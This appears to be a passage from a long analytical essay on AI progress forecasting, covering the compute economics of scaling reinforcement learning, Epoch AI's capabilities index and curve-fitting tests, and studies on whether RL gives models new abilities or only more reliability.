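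| RL compute before the increase, per 100 units of pre-training | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 110 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 110 | 200 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,100 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 9.2 |

The third row is the turning point in Ord's argument. When RL compute equals pre-training compute, ten times more RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large, and beyond that the cost of training rises nearly as fast as RL compute. If training budgets grow fivefold a year, a developer starting with equal amounts needs about a year for the next tenfold increase in RL and more than 16 months for the one after, even if pre-training compute stays the same. OpenAI took four months to make a tenfold increase between o1 and o3.

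Ord then estimates how much more RL would match one of the old steps between GPT models. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Earlier work by Andy Jones, and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, suggests that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference, or three tenfold steps. RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference for the same gain, so it would have to increase by a factor of a million.

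Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by November 2025, which had at most doubled total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres of the original size and using as much electricity as the world produces in five years. Ord concluded that developers could still afford "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL, after which they could no longer scale it up cheaply.

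The factor of a million is much less certain than the 5.5, which is plain arithmetic. The million comes from multiplying two rough exchange rates and extending them over six tenfold steps, although OpenAI's longest published curve covers four. Jones measured the exchange rate between training and inference in programs that play board games, not in language models. With the same exchange rate, the factor would be 1,000 if the RL slope equaled the inference slope, and about 32,000 if it were two thirds of the inference slope. A thousandfold increase would still be expensive, but developers could reach it over several years of normal growth, which would not be enough for a millionfold increase.

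Whether any of this slows progress also depends on pre-training. If more pre-training still improved models as much as it used to, developers could scale it up alongside RL and continue much as before. Ord thinks it no longer does, partly because high-quality text is running short. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-4.5 had ten times more pre-training than GPT-4 and that OpenAI quietly retired it. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI may have dropped GPT-4.5 because smaller models with RL were a better use of its chips at the time, and there are hints that Anthropic has since gone back to larger models with Claude Fable 5.

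### Does RL learn slowly by nature?

Ord has a theoretical reason for expecting poor returns, which is that RL gives a model very little information to learn from. Information is measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. In pre-training, the model learns the right answer at every token. With a vocabulary of about 65,000 possible tokens, each one can carry up to 16 bits, though ordinary text is predictable enough that it usually carries far fewer. In RL on checkable tasks, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single verdict of right or wrong. If it solves the problem with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

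$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit when the chance of success is even and about 0.08 when it is 1%. Ord estimates that, for the same amount of computation, RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pre-training. Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the reduction per hour of training.

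However, a constant inefficiency of this sort can't explain the gentle slope. Suppose RL gets only $1/k$ as much out of each unit of compute as some better method whose score is $a + b\log_{10} C$. Its score is then

$$a + b\log_{10}(C/k) = (a - b\log_{10} k) + b\log_{10} C$$

which is the same line moved to the right. RL starts later but gains just as many points from each tenfold increase. To flatten the slope, RL would have to become less efficient as training goes on.

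That may well happen, because answers get longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did so throughout its training, and a longer answer takes more compute but is still scored only once. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of updates $n$, total compute grows roughly with $n^2$, so $\log n$ grows only half as fast as the logarithm of compute. A model that gains a fixed amount from each tenfold increase in updates would then gain only half that amount from each tenfold increase in compute. This explanation is better for the optimists than Ord's original one, since developers can limit the length of answers or find ways to score them partway through. It also depends on these proportions, which no one has shown to hold for the leading models.

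The number of bits a model gets from RL is also not a direct measure of how much ability it gains. It may take relatively little information to make a base model use the mathematics it learned in pretraining. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 was large, however few bits RL supplied.

### How much of training is RL now?

Scaling up RL stops being cheap when RL compute becomes comparable with pre-training compute, and the leading companies disclose little about how close they are to that point. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described these companies' spending on RL as generally small compared with pre-training. A month later, xAI showed a chart with the two about equal for Grok 4. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that by January 2026 the leading developers were concentrating on RL compute and getting major gains from it.

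Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were "probably not far off" equal amounts of RL and pre-training. The estimate in the February 2026 discussion thread with Tremlett and Ord left more room, with about ten times more RL possible before it caught up with pre-training. Ord allowed for another tenfold increase after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a much larger training run.

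Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has reported using more compute on RL and related later training for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied takes this as a sign of what all the leading companies are doing. But Composer 1.5 is a specialised coding model built on an existing base, and a company that has to pre-train a general-purpose model faces a different choice.

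Counting arithmetic operations also understates how much of a company's hardware RL uses. During RL, the model has to write its answers token by token, which leaves chips idle much of the time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's theoretical speed and pre-training 15–35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, RL with the same number of operations as pre-training would take twice as long on the same chips.

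Developers may not want to use much more compute for RL than for pre-training anyway. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for small models with a fixed budget, the best share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical model of the whole training process, pre-training also gets the largest share, and the best share for RL rises with the budget at first and then falls. Ord suggests a rough ratio of 3 to 1 to 2 for pre-training, RL and inference.

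These results all come from models much smaller than the leading ones, and they conflict on what happens as budgets grow. Some skills, such as working through a long task with tools, may also be very hard to learn from text alone, which would justify more RL than a calculation based on one kind of problem suggests. Still, if the best share for RL is around a quarter, its growth should slow to the rate of total growth sooner than You's argument requires.

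Developers could also keep RL compute growing faster than total compute for a while by moving compute into RL from other research and development. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at all three companies for which it had figures, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. Shifting some of it to RL would be another one-time gain, and would leave less compute for the experiments that produce better methods.

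### How fast the total can grow

Once RL has caught up, further scaling depends on how fast total compute grows, and the figures for that have changed since You wrote. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the largest language-model training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020, a little faster than You assumed. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Isabel Juniewicz and You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

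The table shows how long each quantity takes to grow tenfold at these rates. It includes the record size for an AI data centre, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute, at the pace from o1 to o3 | 1,000-fold | 4 months |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5-fold | 17 months |
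| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 23 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 69 months |

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while developers take a larger share of the chips or train for longer, and they have been doing both. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates that they still have room to increase their share. Developers have less room to keep lengthening training runs. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that total growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

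It is hard to tell whether the largest training runs are still on the fivefold trend. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But companies now say so little about their models that there may have been larger runs outsiders couldn't estimate.

The last row of the table shows the pace that would remain if spending stopped growing, so progress depends on money as much as on chips. So far money has been plentiful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's plans for data centres up to the end of 2027 imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower but still very fast.

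OpenAI has argued that this growth pays for itself, because better models bring in revenue that buys more compute. Its figures show both compute and revenue roughly tripling each year. Ord doubts that the compute causes the revenue and suspects that rising revenue and investment may instead determine how much compute the company can buy. AI companies' growth had not slowed in 2026, but Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes the natural expectation that companies growing three- or fourfold a year will slow as they approach the size of the largest firms in the world, first to twofold growth, then to 50% a year and then to 20–30%.

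### What this view predicted for 2026

Josh You gave the clearest date for a slowdown, suggesting that progress in reasoning models might slow around 2026 if growth in RL compute had fallen to the growth rate of total compute by then. A forecast from early 2026 tried to estimate the size of the slowdown using the 50% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months. After METR added longer tasks to its tests, the more recent models showed a doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

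The forecast attributed this burst to the rapid growth in RL. Its best guess was that progress would start to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still have left models with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, putting them about two years ahead of it. The forecast also allowed that progress might not slow, if AI models became useful enough to speed up AI research before the effect of RL wore off.

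Ord was more cautious about the date. Asked in February 2026 whether a trend that stayed straight through the end of the year would count against the slowdown, Ord expected only "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and an appreciable one from 2027. Developers could still do some more RL at low cost, and a large amount of new computing power was about to arrive. METR's measure might also keep rising because developers were spending more on each task, and a test that ignores cost would not show this. In the longer run, Ord expected growing compute to drive AI progress about half as strongly, unless someone found a new way to turn compute into capability.

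This makes 2026 a fair test of You's timing but a poor test of Ord's. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best models gained about 6 points a year on it before reasoning models appeared, and have gained about 14 a year since. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described that faster rise as a straight line.

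## The case that progress will hold its pace or speed up

People who expect rapid progress to continue can accept most of You's and Ord's arithmetic about RL. They agree that the gains from any one method fade, but they expect developers to find other methods in time, so they give more weight to how fast the best models improve overall. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases this case on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and concludes that AI will probably improve a lot faster than people expect. Anthropic sells AI, but the index comes from Epoch AI, and few people doubt that it has risen quickly. The disagreement is about what the rise implies for the next year or two.

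### How new methods replace old ones

The best example for this view comes from 2024. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that progress sped up just when people were saying that pre-training had hit a wall. RL and longer thinking took over from pre-training. *METR time horizons now 10x year* concludes that capability depends less on compute than people used to believe, because companies can discover methods that get more capability from the same compute.

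Gains have also continued where longer thinking can't easily explain them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes per task to score 65.7%.

A simple model makes the argument more exact. Suppose developers find $\lambda$ new methods a year, and each adds $h$ points to some index before it stops helping. Over many years the average pace is then

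$$\text{points per year} = \lambda h$$

If two new methods arrive each year and each eventually adds 7 points, progress averages 14 points a year. How quickly each method fades doesn't change this average, because a method that delivers its 7 points in six months adds as much in total as one that takes three years. Evidence that RL is running out therefore doesn't show that progress will slow, unless there is also evidence that new methods are becoming rarer or weaker.

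The argument's weakness is that nobody has a good estimate of $\lambda$ or $h$. Since 2023, only the arrival of reasoning models has been large enough to stand out clearly in the data. The formula also gives a long-run average, which could include a gap of a year or two between methods. Such a gap could make a forecast for 2027 badly wrong while hardly affecting one for 2040.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

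Single benchmarks are poor for measuring long trends because models soon get nearly everything right. The ECI combines more than 40 of them. It assumes that each model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$ and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the difference between capability and difficulty:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

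On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 12%, and models at 150, 160 and 170 should score 50%, 88% and 98%. The first 10-point improvement in capability adds 38 percentage points and the last adds only 10, so a harder benchmark is needed to measure differences between very strong models.

Epoch AI uses a computer program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores at once. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. If a model already placed at 150 scores 50% on a new benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is about 150. The new benchmark can then be used to place stronger models that get full marks on the old one.

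The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave every predicted score the same, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the zero point and unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A pace of 14 points a year is therefore meaningless by itself, but the ratio between two paces is meaningful because shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change it.

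Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady rise on the ECI meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and all scores can change slightly when new results are added. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from late October. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is.

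*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead the index, so the top score also doesn't mean that a model can do a person's job.

### The best models since 2023

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to 10 non-reasoning models and another to 13 reasoning models, each of which had set a record for its kind at release. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points a year and the reasoning line by about 14. In September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line was nearly 5 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

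| Release | Record-setting reasoning model | ECI | Value of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

No model beat Claude Fable 5 during the rest of June, July or the first half of August, although OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies all released new models. This pause does not immediately change the trend line, because Epoch AI fits the line only to models that set a record. The pause counts against the trend only if the next record falls below the line.

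Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and by late October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also had 166. In November, Mowshowitz reported 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Epoch AI's trend line, extended from June, gives about 168 for November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 was well above the line but within the interval, so its score is consistent with a steady trend.

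These scores count against You's suggested date for a slowdown, but much less against Ord's later one.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A rising chart can look like a straight line to one person and the start of an explosion to another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, put the question to a test by checking which kinds of curve predict later results best. The researchers used four measures:

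- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- a mathematics index that combines MATH level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from MathArena, a site that tests models on mathematics contests
- an index made from WeirdML, a test in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems

They fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, $y$ is the score, $t$ is time, and the other letters are constants set by the fitting program.

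| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $a + bt$ | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | $a + bt$ for each group | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with a possible bend | $a + bt$, changing at one date | The pace changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | The pace rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | The pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
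| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$ | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | The pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | The pace rises without limit as the date $t_0$ approaches |

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers judged the curves on data they had held back. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve only to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with what came next. They then added one more model, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison, until they reached the end of the data. Their main measure was the typical error over the following six months:

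$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}$$

where $y_k$ is an actual score, $\hat{y}_k$ is the curve's prediction and $n$ is the number of scores in those six months. The researchers chose six months before seeing the results, as a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having enough data to check against. They also calculated errors for the next release alone and for periods of 3, 9 and 12 months.

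The choice of models could also distort the result. For example, progress may look faster than it is if companies release models more often. The researchers therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score day by day, either holding it flat between records or drawing a line from one record to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

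On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did clearly worse than curves that allow progress to speed up. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best across all three. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the results best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that the test doesn't suit what developers have been training for, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. There is also only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could be hard to detect.

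The exception matters because the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers have applied the most RL. The test shows that progress sped up in those fields, but not that it sped up everywhere.

### A line and a curve can look the same

Several accelerating curves predicted the three measures nearly as well as the two lines did. To find the closest rivals, Epoch AI removed one data point at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and ranked the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. For each measure, some accelerating curves did well enough that Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

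A short calculation shows why the data leave so much room. Suppose progress on the ECI had sped up smoothly, from 10 points a year in September 2024 to 18 in June 2026. The best straight line through that curve rises by 14 points a year. If the pace increases by $\Delta r$ over a period of $L$ years, the greatest distance between such a curve and the line is

$$\frac{\Delta r \, L}{16} = \frac{8 \times 1.74}{16} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

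The uncertainty in a single model's score is usually 2 or 3 points either way, so the pace could have almost doubled without showing clearly on the chart. But by June 2027, the curve's forecast is about 7 points higher than the line's, equal to six months of progress at the steady pace.

The record scores are consistent with either steady progress or acceleration. The best score rose at about 9.5 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and at about 18 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. But GPT-5 Pro was 2 points below the fitted line, so dividing the records there makes the first period look slow and the second look fast. Claude Fable 5.2's score is closer to the curve than to the line, which also suggests acceleration, but one model can't settle the question because the next might fall back towards the trend.

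The evidence for the step up in 2024 is stronger because it doesn't depend on such small differences. If the best models had stayed on the non-reasoning line, they would have reached only about 144 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The exact date of the change is less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before o1, and found that the ECI rose almost twice as fast afterward. The same analysis found that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

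The April date may come from the fitting method. The two lines in Epoch AI's later analysis cross in early 2024, so a fit that forces the old and new trends to meet would put the bend several months before reasoning models appeared. Even with the later date, the bend can't be attributed to a single cause, since RL and longer thinking arrived together.

For the winning description, Epoch AI could sort models into reasoning and non-reasoning because it already knew that the distinction mattered. No forecaster knew this in early 2024. Someone who extended the old trend before o1 would have forecast much less progress than followed. It is fair to say that the trend has held since September 2024, but over the longer period it broke once, when progress sped up.

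### Was Claude Mythos Preview another break?

In April 2026 some people thought they were seeing a second break. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic measured both models on its own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Todd interprets Mythos as about six months of normal progress in two. The same gain took about three months if measured to the expected full release instead of the announcement.

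Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to its scores and tried two dates for the bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The estimates differ so much because there was little data after the bend, and the higher one depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart.

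Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos when Todd wrote, so outsiders converted Anthropic's result to Epoch AI's scale. They got about 161, close to the trend, which was just under 160 at the time. Even 161 may have been too high. Todd heard that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which inflated Anthropic's scores. But that mistake can't explain the faster pace on Anthropic's own chart, because stretching a scale changes both slopes by the same factor.

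Todd thought the two indices might disagree because Anthropic's contained more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depended more on mathematics at the top end. A commenter objected that both charts used the same results from Anthropic, and that the conversion only made it possible to add models from OpenAI and Google. If so, different benchmarks can't explain why one chart shows a jump and the other doesn't.

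The more likely reason is that the charts compare Mythos with different models. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, about 2 points below the trend, so Mythos was a large advance for Anthropic but a much smaller one for the field. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days after the Mythos announcement, scored 161.7.

The choice of benchmarks can change which model seems to be ahead. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index and scored 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index made mostly of programming tasks could show an Anthropic model breaking the trend when a general index does not. Todd would give more weight to the programming tasks, because those skills matter most for speeding up AI research.

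Todd considered four explanations for the jump and found the first two most plausible:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which brought later gains forward.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, so that progress on such tasks would keep accelerating.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

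The evidence that Mythos is a larger model is indirect. It cost about five times as much to use, so Todd infers that it might be about five times as large. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic had trained it with about 10²⁷ operations. That would be roughly in line with the long-run growth of training compute, so Mythos may have been a big step for Anthropic but no faster than the industry's usual pace. Claude Opus 4.7, from the cheaper Opus line, was announced nine days after Mythos and fell back to the older trend on Anthropic's index, so the larger model's jump did not immediately carry over to the smaller class.

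The idea about general skills has some appeal, since a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks might need little more to work for several months. The same reader of Todd's article disagreed, arguing that a junior programmer who can finish a task that takes several weeks isn't thereby ready to plan and lead a project with a million lines of code. Todd thought the effect of faster research was still too small to explain the jump, and Anthropic credited the advances it could identify to human work.

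Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it. Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, was only half a point above it in June, and by mid-August the best score was about 2 points below it. On Epoch AI's index, then, spring 2026 did not begin a lasting acceleration. The results are consistent with one company catching up by releasing a larger model. It is again unclear whether the high scores in November mark the start of a lasting acceleration, though this time the leading model has an official score.

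### What could bend the line

The trend will continue only if developers keep getting more compute and better methods, and some of what they used between 2022 and 2026 was available only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares AI with the early web, which spread quickly because computers and telephone lines were already in place. When ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year and could switch to AI chips, and huge amounts of text were already digitized. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year, and Second Thoughts expects some of the conditions behind this growth to fade.

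Hardware capacity for running AI agents has recently grown unusually fast. Epoch AI estimates, as reported in the Russian-language *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold across all AI chips sold to date in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. The difference comes from memory, connections between chips and other features that matter when a model works with a long text. This capacity also helps with training, because models have to write out all their attempts during RL.

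Most of the boost came from one change of chip generation. Epoch AI calculates that an Nvidia GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200, but that the next generation, the VR200, should bring only a 2.2-fold gain. These figures are theoretical, and in a check with one model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half its calculated speed. Either way, Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so newly sold capacity is growing more slowly than the total stock.

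Money could also become a limit. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, the total goes from 11 to 40 to 190. Its growth rate rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold, although neither company has sped up. This effect ends once the faster company makes up most of the total, and total growth will then slow if that company's growth does.

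The price of compute normally falls by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Todd saw this as a possible sign that better models were making each chip more valuable. Higher prices also give developers less compute for the same money, so the rise could accompany faster progress or help to slow it.

More compute would not be enough to keep up the pace of progress if new methods stopped arriving, and outsiders usually learn about new methods late. OpenAI has published data that could help outsiders, showing how the perplexity of its pre-trained models has changed over time. It has also asked other companies to do the same, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a steady fall would show that pre-training was still improving even if gains from RL had begun to fade.

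The trend could also steepen. *METR time horizons now 10x year* mentions that better tools around the models, and a way for models to keep learning after training, might speed up research enough to cause this.

The ECI had one clear break in its trend between March 2023 and November 2026. If breaks happen at random at that rate, the chance of another within a year is about one in four. That estimate is rough because it rests on a single break, which also doesn't show whether the next one would raise or lower the pace. Over six months, a steady 14 points a year is still a better starting point than a guess about which method will stop producing gains first. Over two years, the pace depends on chips, revenue and discoveries, which the index does not measure.

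## The case that the gains are confined to some kinds of task

The steady rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index shows that models are getting better at benchmarks. Some researchers accept this but doubt that the improvement is general. They make two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. The first is that RL only makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do, so the gains will end once the model does those things nearly every time. The second is that RL works well only where a program can score the answers, and that what a model learns there doesn't carry over to work that is hard to score. If the second is right, AI could keep advancing in mathematics for years while changing most people's jobs much less.

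### Reliability or new ability

Pass@N can test the argument about reliability. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained model as N grows.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and for Llama 3.1 8B. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Two other RL-trained models started nearly 30% ahead of their base models, which still overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The results were similar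 for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

A base model might do well at large N by guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the AIME problems that the models got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had reached the right answer to seven of them. One case was unclear, but the model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the other six. That is a small sample, but guessing can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

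The training seemed to narrow the range of problems the models could solve. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (Pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell. On the AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could.

These results still leave room for large gains from RL. Yue and colleagues tried six RL methods, and with each one the trained model's Pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's Pass@256. A method that closed this gap would have greatly improved Pass@1 without teaching the model to solve any new problems.

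The base model's limits also may not be permanent. In the researchers' tests, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its own base model at both small and large N. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, so training on its solutions could give the smaller model methods that RL alone had not produced. If this holds at the frontier, RL's gains depend on developers continuing to improve their base models.

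A month later, in *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reported the opposite result, that RL could widen the range of problems a model solves if the training went on for long enough. The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model had solved few problems. The two studies did not strictly contradict each other, because Yue and colleagues had left open whether more RL would change their result, but they encouraged very different expectations about what more RL would do.

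### Both results in one experiment

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, then measured each model's coverage (Pass@N at large N). The most common result, especially in mathematics, matched what Yue and colleagues had reported. The trained model had a higher Pass@1 but a lower Pass@1,024 than the base model.

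On the BoxNet puzzles, however, Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1,024 also rose, though its Pass@1 fell. Whether coverage rises or falls could depend on the model, since the same mathematics training moved Qwen's and Gemma's coverage of the 2025 AIME in opposite directions. It could also depend on the training problems. Training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems had opposite effects on Qwen's coverage of CodeContests, a set of programming problems.

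To see how the answers themselves had changed, the researchers compared 16 answers from the base Qwen model with 16 from the trained one on 240 questions. They used a language model to describe the strategy behind each answer and group similar ones. Answers with different notation or arithmetic could count as the same strategy, but solving a problem by algebra and solving it by checking every case counted as different strategies.

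The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. One programming question was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list. The base model tried three strategies across its 16 answers, while the trained model used the same strategy in all 16 of its answers.

But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, about finding two patterns near each other in a text, the base model compared the positions pair by pair every time. The trained model used a faster method, binary search, in 11 of its 16 answers.

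This doesn't show that RL invented those strategies. If the base model uses a strategy once in 100 answers, the chance that it is missing from a sample of 16 is

$$0.99^{16} \approx 85\%$$

Even a second batch of 16 answers from the base model would probably contain a few strategies missing from the first. The programming example is better evidence of a real change. If the base model had used binary search in 17% of its answers, the chance of seeing none in 16 would have been only about 5%. Its true rate was therefore probably below 17%, compared with 69% after training, but it may not have been zero.

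### Solving new problems with old strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by dividing each answer into two steps, choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. The model's chance of solving a problem with a particular strategy is its chance of choosing that strategy times its chance of carrying it out correctly. Its overall chance of solving the problem is the sum of these products over all the strategies that can work.

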